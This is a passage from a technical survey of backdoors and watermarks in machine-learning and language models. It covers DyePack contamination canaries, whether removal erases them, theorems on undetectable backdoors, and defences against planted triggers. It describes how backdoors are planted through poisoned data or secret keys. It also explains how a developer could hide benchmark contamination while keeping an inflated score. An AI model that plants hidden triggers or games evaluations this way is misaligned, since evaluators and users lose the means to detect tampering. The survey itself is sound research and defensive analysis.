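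$$\max\left\{\ln\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}},\ \ln\frac{1-\text{FPR}}{1-\text{TPR}}\right\}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how much one record can change the probability of any output. If a test detects the canary 90% of the time with a 5% false alarm rate, $\varepsilon$ is at least $\ln 18\approx 2.9$. Backdoor removal can't erase this canary because the canary is in the prompt.

### DyePack: triggers with random answers

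Canaries that work as backdoors are the most directly at risk from backdoor removal. One example is DyePack, the scheme by Cheng and colleagues described in the first section. Similar triggers had already been used to mark image datasets so that their owners could detect unauthorised use. DyePack added an exact calculation of the test's false positive rate.

The calculation is needed because a single trigger proves very little. Suppose the phrase "Go with your gut feeling" marks some ten-option questions, and their planted answer is always A. A model that picks A whenever it is unsure would look guilty. Cheng and colleagues therefore use several triggers and draw the answer for each at random:

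1. The test's author chooses $B$ trigger phrases and divides the possible outputs into $K$ groups. For a ten-option test, each option is a group, so $K=10$.
2. For each trigger, the author draws one group at random, independently of the others, and makes it the planted answer to every question with that trigger.
3. The author shuffles these questions into the genuine ones and publishes the whole set.
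4. To check a model, the author finds its most common answer to the questions with each trigger. A trigger counts as a match if that answer is the planted one.

An uncontaminated model's answer to a trigger may be very predictable, but it matches the planted answer with probability $1/K$ because the author drew that answer without reference to the model. The draws are independent, so the number of matches follows a binomial distribution. The probability of reaching a given number of matches by chance comes from the same formula as for ownership watermarks, with $N=B$ and $p=1/K$. Owners often have to estimate $p$ by testing other models, whereas here it is exactly $1/K$ for every model that didn't train on the test.

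The experiments covered five models with 7 to 8 billion weights each: Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen-2.5, Mistral and Gemma. The researchers trained each model for a single pass over a test after replacing a tenth of its items with canaries. They used parts of two multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench-Hard, and 10,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions with open-ended answers. For Alpaca, they sorted replies into ten groups by their opening words, such as "Ah, an interesting one!". The results with eight triggers were as follows.

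| Dataset | Answer groups | Matches in the five contaminated models | False positive rate for the weakest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 8 in four models, 7 in Llama-3.1 | 7.3 in 10 million |
| Big-Bench-Hard | 7 | 8 in all five | 1.7 in 10 million |
| Alpaca | 10 | 8 in four models, 4 in Llama-2 | 0.5% |

The paper prints 5.02% for the last figure, but its formula gives 0.502%. With six triggers on Alpaca, Llama-2 again matched four, which has a false positive rate of 0.127%.

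No uncontaminated model matched more than one trigger in any of these tests. But when only one trigger was used on MMLU-Pro, two of the five uncontaminated models matched it by chance, so the scheme needs several triggers.

The theorem protects innocent developers but does not guarantee that the test will catch guilty ones. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that detection depends on the model learning and keeping the backdoors.

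### What partial removal does to the evidence

Suppose a ten-option test has eight triggers, and a removal method has broken some of them. The second column below gives the probability that an uncontaminated model would do at least as well by chance. The third column assumes that each trigger in a contaminated model has an independent 50% chance of surviving and that a broken trigger still matches one time in ten, so each trigger has a 0.55 chance of matching.

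| At least this many matches | Uncontaminated model | Contaminated model after half-successful removal |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 in 100 million | 0.8% |
| 7 | 7.3 in 10 million | 6% |
| 6 | 2.3 in 100,000 | 22% |
| 5 | 0.04% | 48% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 74% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 91% |
| 2 | 19% | 98% |

Eight matches are practically proof that the model trained on the test. If one trigger is lost, the result is 73 times as likely to occur by chance, but the remaining seven matches are still overwhelming evidence. Four matches would support an accusation against a single suspected model, but an author who checked 200 models that had not trained on the test would expect to accuse one of them wrongly. Two matches are worthless as evidence, because nearly one in five such models would have them.

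An author who requires four matches would catch about three-quarters of the half-cleaned models. But the assumption of independence favors the author. A method such as Locphylax, which makes all triggers lead to the same answer before correcting them, would probably break all eight or none.

Only weakening each trigger may not help the developer much, because DyePack counts a trigger as a match if the planted option is the most common answer. Suppose 50 questions contain one trigger, and after cleaning the trigger works on only 20% of them. If the other answers are spread evenly over the ten options, the planted option gets about 14 answers and each of the others about 4. The trigger still counts as a match, so reducing its success rate from 100% to 20% may not change the verdict. Removal has to be nearly complete before a trigger stops counting.

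### Would removal work on canary backdoors?

Cheng and colleagues did not test DyePack against any removal method, and no one else appears to have directly tested whether a canary backdoor survives removal. The answer therefore has to be inferred from related experiments.

The DyePack study's closest test to backdoor removal was one of dilution. The researchers mixed about 1,500 MMLU-Pro questions with 5,200 from Big-Bench-Hard, trained models on both together, and checked for the MMLU-Pro canaries. With eight triggers, two models matched all eight, Llama-3.1 matched seven, Llama-2 six and Gemma five. Even five matches have a false positive rate of only 0.04%. But the other questions were part of the same training run and nobody chose them to weaken the canaries, so this is weak evidence about whether canaries survive deliberate cleaning.

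*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer to testing removal. The researchers planted one backdoor in a model and then trained in a second, harmless one, as a defender might do to displace the first. In the 100 cases where the second backdoor took hold, the first was gone in 56, fully working in 15, partly working in 10 and rerouted in 19. Neither the type of trigger nor how much of the model they retrained reliably predicted the outcome. These percentages may not apply to canaries, because the original backdoors made AI agents misbehave, whereas a canary only makes a model pick a wrong option.

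The MEraser experiments, which erased memorised watermark pairs, also suggest that canaries are vulnerable. A canary is in one respect an easier target than most watermarks, because the same phrase appears in many questions with the same answer, so the model learns a general rule. Most removal methods have been developed for triggers of that kind. A method that looks only for harmful answers should leave both canaries and watermarks intact.

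Unlike most thieves, the developer also has the poisoned data. Eight phrases that each recur in many questions, always with the same option marked correct, are not hard to find in a published test. A dishonest developer could delete those questions before training, leaving no backdoor to remove. Someone who found the phrases only after training could use the stronger removal methods that require a known trigger. Cheng and colleagues argue that defences of this sort at least discourage cheating by making it more work. That may be true if the cheater has to do full backdoor removal, but searching for repeated phrases takes very little effort.

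DyePack therefore seems better suited to catching careless developers than determined ones. Carelessness is common, since tests often enter training data through ordinary web pages. But a careless developer, or a customer who adapts the contaminated model, might later remove backdoors from it as a safety measure and unknowingly destroy the evidence.

### Losing the evidence but keeping the score

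A model trained on a contaminated test learns the correct answers to the genuine questions and can give them without a trigger. In the training formula from the first section, these questions belong to the ordinary set $D$ and the canaries to the triggered set $D'$. A good removal method undoes what the model learned from $D'$ while preserving its accuracy on ordinary inputs, which here include the memorised test questions. The method would therefore erase the evidence of contamination but leave the test score inflated.

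In the DyePack experiments, training on the test data raised Llama-2's accuracy on the genuine MMLU-Pro questions from 16% to between 58% and 66%, depending on the number of triggers. Qwen-2.5's accuracy rose from 61% to about 76%. If someone then cleaned Llama-2 so that only two triggers matched, the model would still appear much improved, but the test's creator could not show that it had trained on the test data.

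No experiment has shown this with canaries, but a similar gap between evidence and score has appeared with other detectors. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on half the questions from six benchmarks. They then used the model's confidence in its answers to try to tell those questions from the other half. Three simple detectors ranked a question from training above an unseen one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After brief reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good answers) on clean questions, that figure dropped to about 58%.

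However, the model's average score was 45.6%, compared with 40.5% for an uncontaminated model that had gone through the same stages, so the contamination still raised the score by about five points. Wang and colleagues report a lasting inflation of 7.1 points, but they compare against an uncontaminated model that was not trained with reinforcement learning.

They attribute the effect to a feature of the reinforcement learning method that limits how far each example can move the model. This limit makes the model nearly as confident on unseen questions as on memorised ones, which shrinks the confidence gap that the detectors rely on. Four more rounds of ordinary fine-tuning on clean data did not hide the contamination, and scores kept rising. A DyePack trigger doesn't depend on that gap, so the same training might leave it intact. The experiment shows that a developer can unintentionally lose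 the evidence of contamination through routine training and still benefit from the higher score.

A canary might leave a trace in the weights even after it stops working. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a method that ranks possible triggers by the marks that fine-tuning leaves. In one Qwen model, the trigger still ranked first even though the backdoor no longer worked. A test's author could use this method to look for the eight known phrases, but only if the developer published the weights, and the result would lack DyePack's exact false positive rate.

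Finding no matches therefore shows very little about a model that may have been cleaned. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) similarly concludes that black-box tests in general cannot rule out that a closed model trained on a benchmark, so it recommends that developers report the model's contamination status as "unknown" where that is true.

Test authors can also correct the score directly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* recalculates each model's result with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first place among the four models to last. The correction underrates a model that could have solved some of those items anyway. It also misses items the model memorised but didn't recite, so a cleaning method that stopped the recitation would defeat it too.

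Fresh questions don't have this weakness. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of medical physics calculations, still puts a canary string in every item, but it generates its 1,200 items from a secret key. The researchers publish a hash of the items' parameters as a commitment and run the test themselves when a developer asks. If the items leak, they can generate a new set from a new key, and a model that memorised the old answers will have to work out the new ones.

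## What has been proved about detection and removal

The experiments so far show which marks failed against which tools, but they can't show that a mark would survive an untried tool, or that a model has no backdoors beyond the ones somebody looked for. A proof can cover every possible tool, but only by limiting something else, such as the remover's computing power or the kind of task the model performs. A proof's usefulness to an owner or a defender depends mostly on those limits.

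### A watermark, a defence or a transferable attack

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) contains the theorem closest to the conflict between owners and defenders. The paper proves that every learning task has at least one of three things: a watermark that is hard to remove, a defence against hostile queries, or a "transferable attack" that fools every model of limited size.

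A task here means sorting strings of $n$ bits into two classes. Each task has a fixed distribution of inputs and a correct label for each input, and $\mathrm{err}(f)$ is the probability that a model $f$ mislabels an input drawn from that distribution. All three definitions are games between two parties, with a target error $\varepsilon$. Each party is a circuit, a fixed network of logic gates, and its size is the number of gates, which is roughly the number of elementary operations it can perform.

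In the *watermark* game, the owner produces a model and a batch of secret queries. The other party receives both and returns answers. The watermark works under four conditions:

- The model is accurate, with $\mathrm{err}(f)\le\varepsilon$.
- Somebody with the owner's resources who trains a model independently gets at most $2\varepsilon$ of the secret queries wrong.
- Every remover below a certain size gets more than $2\varepsilon$ of them wrong, whatever it does with the model.
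- No such remover can reliably tell the secret queries from ordinary ones.

The owner therefore recognises a stolen model by its planted mistakes.

In the *defence* game, the defender trains a model and hands it to an attacker, who sends back a batch of queries. The defender must raise an alarm if the model gets more than a fraction $7\varepsilon$ of the batch wrong, and must not raise one on ordinary queries.

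In a *transferable attack*, the attacker supplies only queries, not a model. Every opponent of limited size gets more than a $2\varepsilon$ fraction of them wrong and can't tell them from ordinary inputs.

The theorem gives sizes for each case, in terms of a budget $S$:

| What exists | Size of the party using it | Size of the opponents it withstands | With $S=10^{12}$, ignoring logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
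| Watermark | $S$ | $o(\sqrt S/\log S)$ | Owner $10^{12}$, removers about $10^6$ |
| Defence | $O(S)$ | $o(\sqrt S/\log S)$ | Defender about $10^{12}$, attackers about $10^6$ |
| Transferable attack | $S$ | $S$ | Both $10^{12}$ |

If the task has a watermark of this kind, an owner of size $10^{12}$ is therefore guaranteed one only against removers a million times smaller, of size $10^6$. Including the logarithmic factor (base 2) lowers the remover's size to about 25,000. These figures are only illustrative, because $o(\cdot)$ limits how fast the remover's size may grow with $S$ but doesn't fix it for any particular $S$.

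The full version of the theorem also requires that circuits of size about $\sqrt S/\log S$ can learn the task. In the example, training can use a circuit of size at most about $10^6$, and the owner can use one of about the square of that size. If training itself took a circuit of size $10^{12}$, the owner would need one of about $10^{24}$. The guarantee then holds against removers who lack the compute to train their own model, much like persistency in Adi and colleagues' scheme, but it requires an enormous amount of computation from the owner.

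### Where the square root comes from

The proof sets an owner against a remover in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Each side picks a circuit of size $s\approx\sqrt S/\log S$. The owner's circuit outputs a model and secret queries. The remover's circuit outputs answers $y$ and an alarm bit $b$, where $b=1$ means that it believes the queries are a test. The remover's score is

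$$\tfrac12\Pr_{\text{secret}}\big[\mathrm{err}(f)>\varepsilon\ \text{or}\ \mathrm{err}(y)\le2\varepsilon\ \text{or}\ b=1\big]+\tfrac12\Pr_{\text{ordinary}}\big[\mathrm{err}(f)>\varepsilon\ \text{or}\ (\mathrm{err}(y)\le2\varepsilon\ \text{and}\ b=0)\big].$$

The remover scores on a secret query if it either answers the query well or recognises it as secret. It scores on an ordinary query if it answers well without mistaking it for a secret one. The remover also scores if the owner's model is bad.

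There are finitely many circuits of a given size, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem each side has a best strategy, which may be a random mixture of circuits, possibly exponentially many. But Lipton and Young showed that a mixture of about $\log M$ circuits does nearly as well, where $M$ is the number of circuits available. Since $M$ is at most $2^{3s\log s}$, about $s\log s$ circuits are enough. A single machine that can run any of them needs roughly $s$ circuits of size $s$, or $s^2\approx S$ gates, which is why the theorem has a square root.

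What happens next depends on the remover's score when both sides play their best:

1. If it is at least 19/24, the remover's strategy becomes a defence. The defender trains a model $f$, runs the strategy on incoming queries, and raises the alarm if the strategy does, or if its answers differ from $f$'s on more than $3\varepsilon$ of the queries. If $f$ were wrong on more than $7\varepsilon$ without an alarm, the strategy would be wrong on more than $4\varepsilon$, which a successful remover can't often allow.
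2. If it is lower, no remover of size $s$ reliably beats the owner's queries. Either an independent trainer of size $S$ can answer them correctly, which makes them a watermark, or no one of that size can, which makes them a transferable attack.

The constants are weak. In the watermark case, the marked model need only be accurate with probability 10/24. A remover may succeed up to 79% of the time, while some independent trainer passes the test at least 87.5% of the time. An owner who accused everyone who failed might therefore catch only 21% of removers and wrongly accuse the independent trainer 12.5% of the time. In the defence case, the defender may raise a false alarm on 46% of ordinary batches. A different one of the three outcomes may also hold at each input length, so the theorem guarantees only that one of them holds for at least a third of lengths.

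Głuch and colleagues infer from the bounds that, as a rule of thumb, a defender needs a budget of about $T^2$ against an attacker with budget $T$, if a defence exists. The rule can't be used to determine which case a real task falls into. Checking all circuits to find the best strategies is infeasible, so they suggest approximate game-solving algorithms that use neural networks in place of circuits.

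They do prove that the third case, a transferable attack, requires a kind of computational hardness. The task must contain two sources of data that differ greatly but that circuits of limited size can't tell apart. A task without this hardness must have a watermark or a defence. In their example of a transferable attack, encrypting half the inputs provides the hardness. The attacker learns the boundary between the classes from the unencrypted half, picks points close to it and encrypts them, and the defender can't see that the points are unusually hard.

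### A task can have both

The theorem guarantees at least one of the three, and in some examples two hold. Those examples use the *VC dimension* of a class of rules, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes if the number is above $t$" have VC dimension 1. They can label a single number either way, but given two numbers, no rule accepts the smaller and rejects the larger.

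Głuch and colleagues showed that a defender of polynomial size can withstand attackers of any size if the VC dimension grows only polynomially with the length of the input. The defender runs an earlier algorithm that abstains on suspicious inputs, and raises an alarm if the algorithm abstains too often.

The watermark example has $100d^2$ numbered items, exactly $d$ of which are special. The class of possible labelings has VC dimension $d$. The owner studies a sample of about $d/\varepsilon$ items, secretly picks about $1/\varepsilon$ special items, and trains a model to call them ordinary. A remover of size $d/100$ sees too few items to tell the secret set from a random one, so it can't correct the planted mistakes.

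One step of the published proof needs repair. To show that an independent trainer would pass, the proof treats the secret items as a random sample of all items. But the secret items are all special, and a trainer who had never seen them would probably call them ordinary too. The step can be repaired when $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/\sqrt d$, because a trainer with the owner's budget has then very likely seen at least one of the secret items and can infer that the whole batch is special.

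With that restriction, the same task has both a watermark and a defence. The watermark is guaranteed to withstand removers of size $d/100$, but the defender reads about $d\log^2 d/\varepsilon^3$ labelled examples, so the guarantee doesn't cover anyone large enough to run the defence.

### What the theorem leaves out

The defender in the theorem trains the model and only has to detect or withstand hostile queries, whereas a downstream defender has to clean a model that someone else trained. So the theorem does not prove that a model with a removable backdoor must also have a removable watermark, or that an owner's success in watermarking a model makes cleaning it impossible.

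The theorem's definition of removal also covers more than changes to the weights. The remover only has to answer correctly, so a filter that suppresses the planted answers would count. The theorem requires a watermark's secret queries to look ordinary, which excludes the gibberish triggers used by schemes such as Instructional Fingerprinting.

Finally, the proof concerns classification. With two possible labels, producing the right answer and recognising it are the same problem. The proof does not carry over to generated text, where one can be much harder than the other. Głuch and colleagues point to later work by Głuch and Goldwasser on tasks where detecting a hostile input is strictly harder than correcting the model's output with extra computation. A defender may therefore do better by cleaning the output than by trying to detect the attack.

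### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors provably cannot be detected. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to alter a few digits of any application so that the model approves it. The paper describes two ways to build such a backdoor, which differ in what an inspector is allowed to examine.

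One way to plant a backdoor uses digital signatures and works on any classifier. In a signature scheme, the holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with a public key. The company adds the checking procedure to the model and treats part of each input as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the company chose. Assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), nobody without the secret key can find an input on which the altered model differs from the original, even by studying the weights. But someone who studies the weights may notice the checking procedure, so the backdoor's presence is hidden only from people who can do no more than query the model.

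The other way hides the backdoor from people who have the weights and the training data too, but it covers only some simple networks. One of them computes

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big),$$

where training normally draws the vectors $g_i$ at random and learns only the weights $w_i$. The company instead draws the $g_i$ from a distribution that looks random but is aligned with a secret key. Adding the key to an input shifts each cosine by about half a turn. Since $\cos(\theta+\pi)=-\cos\theta$, every term changes sign, and so does the answer. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. The company can follow the agreed training procedure exactly and tamper only with the random numbers.

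*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) uses the same definition of a planted backdoor and studies obfuscated networks, whose workings are deliberately scrambled, and language models.

With the signature method, an owner could show triggers to a judge more safely than in Adi and colleagues' scheme. The owner could reveal as many as a dispute requires, because seeing examples doesn't help anyone produce new ones. The cosine construction lacks this property, because anyone who sees one input with and without the trigger can work out the key. But a thief who has the weights might find the signature-checking procedure and remove it. A thief who trained a new model on the old one's answers to ordinary inputs would not copy the watermark.

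Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that the owner of any neural network can convert it into one of roughly the same size, with one extra layer, that gradient descent never changes, whatever the training data or loss. Clean fine-tuning would remove nothing from such a network, so there can be no general proof that fine-tuning removes backdoors. The construction isn't a very practical way to hide a backdoor, though, because a customer who tried to fine-tune the model would notice that it learned nothing. It also offers no protection against pruning, merging or copying.

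The defender can't rely on a test to certify that a finished model is clean. One alternative is for the company to prove that it trained the model correctly, with a proof that also covers the random numbers used in training. Another is *smoothing*, which adds a little random noise to copies of each input and averages the model's answers over them. Under certain smoothness conditions on the task, this blocks triggers that change the input much less than the noise does. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can choose a trigger that changes the input more, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate.

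### Backdoors planted through training labels

These constructions put the secret into the random numbers or the weights. Most backdoors and watermarks in the removal experiments were instead planted through labelled training examples. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a trigger rule planted this way can't be as well protected.

The argument is short. Let $V(x)$ be 1 if $x$ contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker trains a model on a set $S$ of inputs labelled by $V$, and the model learns to produce the payload exactly when $V(x)=1$. Anyone can then predict $V$ by checking whether the model produces the payload:

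$$h_S(x)=B(\mathrm{Train}(S),x),$$

where $B$ is 1 if the payload appears. The attacker's training procedure is therefore itself a method for learning the trigger rule. A defender who has as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule equally well. If the rule is too hard for any efficient method to learn, the attacker can't plant it this way either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using trigger rules that depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the key was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the key made the rule as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem.

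The proof assumes that the defender has a set of inputs already labelled as triggered or not, which defenders usually lack. It is about reconstructing the trigger rule, which is a different task from detecting or removing a backdoor. It adds almost nothing for a watermark made of ten memorised pairs, because a thief who has seen all ten triggers has no rule left to reconstruct. It matters more for schemes such as CTCC, whose contradiction trigger is a general rule that someone could learn from enough exposed examples.

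### Removal without detection

A defender who can't find a backdoor may still be able to remove it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see.

The starting point is a program that adds and subtracts modulo $n$ but gives wrong results on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To compute $x+y$, the user picks a random number $u$, has the program compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then has it add the two results, so that $u$ cancels out. Each of the three steps fails at most 15% of the time, so the final answer is right at least 55% of the time. A majority vote over many values of $u$ is almost always right, even though the user never learns which inputs the program gets wrong.

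An attacker who plants a backdoor chooses which inputs the model gets wrong, so the method has to send the model random queries even when the input of interest is a trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues do this for tasks where the correct answer is close to a linear function of $n$ numbers. For an input $x^*$, they pick two random points on a line through $x^*$ so that each point, on its own, is uniformly distributed over the input region. A model that is accurate on most inputs is probably accurate at both points. Fitting a straight line to the model's outputs at these points gives the answer at $x^*$ without querying the model there. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of an occasional bad pair.

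The method needs no labelled data and its number of queries doesn't depend on $n$, whereas training a linear model from scratch would take at least on the order of $n$ examples. But the method magnifies the submitted model's errors, so to get an answer within $\delta$, that model must usually be accurate to within $\delta/20n$, which is 20,000 times finer when $n=1000$. The method also extends to polynomials of degree $d$, where errors grow by a factor of order $(nd^2)^d$, or about 16 million for $n=1000$ and $d=2$, before constants.

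A stronger result applies to some functions of yes-or-no inputs. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, each of which depends on whether a particular group of inputs contains an odd number of yeses. If every parity in the correct function has a large enough weight, they must all appear in any sufficiently accurate model, even a backdoored one. The defender extracts the list of parities from the submitted model and estimates their weights again from fresh data, so the attacker controls neither the list nor the weights. This takes polynomial time for decision trees of depth $\log n$, whereas researchers conjecture that learning such functions from random examples alone takes longer than polynomial time.

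The security guarantee is that the cleaned model comes from nearly the same probability distribution whatever model the defender started with. Let $\mathcal G_f$ be the distribution of cleaned models obtained from $f$, and $\mathcal G^{\text{ideal}}$ a fixed distribution that does not depend on $f$. If the distance between them is at most $\mu$ for every accurate $f$, then for a watermarked model and an unmarked one,

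$$\mathrm{TV}(\mathcal G_{\text{marked}},\mathcal G_{\text{unmarked}})\le2\mu.$$

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, and $\mu$ is negligible. So no test of the cleaned model, even with unlimited computing power, can show that it came from the owner's model. Intrinsic fingerprints also disappear. Where this method applies, a defender can't both remove every possible backdoor and keep the owner's proof of ownership inside the model.

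The method for linear functions is less thorough, ensuring only that each answer lies within $\delta$ of the correct one. Goldwasser and colleagues note that an attacker can control where in that range the answer falls. An owner might therefore be able to hide a mark in deviations too small for the defender to care about. An improved version removes any consistent bias, but the attacker can still affect how much the answers vary.

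These results all depend on assumptions about the task. The defender can check the submitted model's accuracy with a few random examples, but generally has to assume that the correct answers follow a linear, polynomial or parity-based pattern. No one has shown that language model tasks follow such a pattern.

### Catching the trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who does not modify the model but inspects each input before trusting the answer. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function $f$. The trigger $x^*$ is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker replaces $f$ with a function $f^*$ from the same class that gives a different answer at $x^*$ but differs from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either $f$ with a random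 input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and must tell which pair it received.

Defence is possible only because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose it, the clean and backdoored functions could swap roles, because a function with an exception at one point looks the same whether an attacker added the exception or it was there from the start.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of success is

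$$\max\big(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)\big),$$

where VC is the VC dimension of the class and $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The defender learns from a small random sample of the model's own answers, predicts the answer for the input in question, and repeats this with new samples. If most predictions disagree with the model, the defender rejects the input. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that changes one input in a million, the failure rate is around one in a thousand, up to that constant. If the backdoor changes one input in a hundred, the guarantee is no better than a coin toss. Large neural networks have enormous VC dimensions, so the bound covers only extremely rare triggers in them.

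Efficient defence is harder. Christiano and colleagues proved that it is possible for every class of functions that can be learned efficiently, and for some that can't. For polynomial-size decision trees with uniformly distributed inputs, defence takes no longer than evaluating the tree once. For polynomial-size circuits, no efficient defence exists under certain cryptographic assumptions, because the attacker can scramble the circuit so thoroughly that no efficient algorithm can find the change at the trigger.

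The same results apply to a thief who wants to spot an owner's queries and suppress the planted answers. An owner who draws triggers at random from ordinary inputs gets no lasting protection if the model's task is easy to learn. Scrambling could protect the watermark, but it would protect a malicious backdoor equally well. The theorem doesn't cover gibberish triggers, because they have almost no chance of being drawn from the ordinary distribution.

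The three models of defence are hard to compare because they give the attacker different powers:

| Work | Who chooses the task | Who chooses the hostile input | What the defender must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Głuch and colleagues | Nature | The attacker | Raise an alarm or answer correctly, with a model the defender trained |
| Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) | Nature | The attacker | Replace the model, or its answer, with a clean one |
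| Christiano and colleagues | The attacker | Chance | Recognise the trigger |

### Backdoors that look like natural features

A defender who has the training data can look for the planted examples instead. Many methods assume that these examples are outliers. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that without some assumption about how the data is structured, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally. If every photograph with a certain yellow square has the label "stop sign", the data alone can't show whether the square is an attacker's patch or a real part of the signs in that country.

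"Rethinking Backdoor Attacks" (Khaddaj et al., 2023) assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. Under that assumption, it presents a detection algorithm that has theoretical guarantees and also works in practice. A defender can use the algorithm when the attacker needed a powerful trigger, but an attacker who accepts a weaker one may escape detection.

This gives test authors a reason to make canary backdoors resemble ordinary patterns in the questions. DyePack's repeated phrases may be too strong to escape detection. An owner's watermark is less exposed to this kind of detection, because a thief usually has only the weights.

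### Unremovable marks in open-weight language models

One proof of unremovability covers language models whose weights are public. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024) starts from an ideal model $M^*$, which the owner changes slightly to get the published model $M'$. Someone who knew enough to train a model as good as $M^*$ could always avoid the mark, so the proof assumes that the remover's knowledge is limited. To the remover, the weights of $M^*$ are normally distributed around those of $M'$, which means the remover knows roughly how far away the original is but not in which direction. Under this assumption, any altered model that still produces good text keeps a high score on the owner's secret test of the weights, and a high score means that its text carries the mark.

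This is an output watermark and has no trigger or payload, so the proof doesn't show that a planted conditional behaviour can survive removal. A defender trying to break links between triggers and answers would have no particular reason to disturb the watermark. The assumption about the remover's knowledge is also hard to satisfy, because anyone who fine-tunes the model on good text that the owner didn't produce gains some information about which direction leads to better writing. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) tested whether existing watermarks for open-weight models, along with a new variant, survive later changes to the model, and found that none was truly durable.

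## Whether a benign insertion can be told from a malicious one

A planted behaviour in a model may be an attack or an owner's mark. The proofs about backdoors don't help a defender decide which, because in them the payload can be any wrong answer and no term represents harm or purpose. Much of the literature rests on the assumption that no test could tell the two apart.

### The argument and its premises

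The case for that view runs as follows:

1. An ownership watermark and a malicious backdoor are both links between a trigger and a payload.
2. A detector responds to the link, and nothing in the weights records why somebody planted it.
3. So a detector that finds one will find the other, and a tool that removes one will remove the other.

Watermarks and malicious backdoors use the same mechanism, because training links a trigger to an output in the same way for both. *Unharmful Backdoor-based Client-side Watermarking in Federated Learning* (Luo and Chow, 2024) calls watermarks and harmful backdoors "the same technique". But they can still differ in how many inputs trigger them and in what the model then outputs, and a detector can measure both.

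Detectors can't identify intent directly, but some use the payload, which is often good evidence of it. For example, SANDE, a defence that Rachapudi and colleagues tested, looks for inputs that reproduce a payload the defender already suspects, so it should be no more likely than BEEAR to flag a harmless watermark. Detectors that ignore the payload can flag things that nobody planted. Neural Cleanse can mistake a strong natural feature for a trigger, and *Deep Learning Backdoors*, by Li and colleagues, gives deer antlers as an example.

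Even a tool that ignores the payload can find an attack and miss a watermark, or the reverse, without any information about their purpose. Each such tool looks for a particular kind of link between trigger and output. Neural Cleanse, for example, looks for a patch that triggers the backdoor on every image. It can miss a "partial" backdoor, which works only on images from one class, and it can probably also miss a watermark made of a few memorised pictures.

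*BackFlush* (Rachapudi et al.) comes closest to testing the conclusion directly. Its detector trains the suspect model on a new trigger and compares the initial loss with that of a clean model. A backdoored model starts with a lower loss, and the gap was about the same whether the model had one backdoor or nine. The paper reports no test on a model that contained only a watermark, so it is unclear whether the detector would also flag a benign watermark.

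In the paper's removal tests on Mistral-7B, Fine-Mixing and BEEAR reduced the attack success rate to similar levels, 28% and 30%, but the watermark disappeared after Fine-Mixing and survived BEEAR. Locphylax reduced the rate to 13% and left the watermark working, although it is payload-blind and might have been expected to destroy it. This evidence is weak because the paper doesn't identify the watermark scheme, and another of its tables lists BEEAR and Locphylax as failing to preserve watermarks. If the results are right, though, a tool that weakens a malicious backdoor doesn't always destroy a watermark in the same model.

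Because attackers can borrow watermarking techniques, a removal tool that leaves in place everything with the form of a watermark will also leave some malicious backdoors. A malicious backdoor still differs from a benign watermark because its harm has to appear somewhere in the model's behavior. The remaining questions are whether a defender can observe that harm and, if not, which records could help.

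### Six criteria

There are six candidate criteria for telling a benign insertion from a malicious one. They draw on evidence from the model itself and from other sources.

| Criterion | What the weights or behaviour can show | What only outside records can show |
|---|---|---|
| Is the payload harmful? | The reply, once the tester has the trigger | What the model's output will control |
| Could the trigger occur in ordinary use? | How often a sample of ordinary inputs sets it off | Whether the sample resembles real use |
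| Who planted it? | Which version of the model first responds to it | Who trained that version |
| Did they disclose it? | Nothing | The disclosure and its date |
| Did the user consent? | Nothing | The contract or licence |
| Could a third party exploit it? | What the trigger does for anyone who has it | Who has it, and whether it has leaked |

The most natural criterion is whether the payload is harmful, and insecure code or abuse is enough to identify an insertion as malicious. The criterion is less reliable when the harm depends on the setting. A model that outputs the word "velmorin" does no damage in a chat window, but it could crash a program that expects a number. Testers also see only the payloads that their inputs trigger.

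A tester can estimate how easily ordinary use sets off the behaviour. If none of $n$ randomly chosen ordinary inputs activates it, the true activation rate $q$ is, with 95% confidence, at most the value that solves

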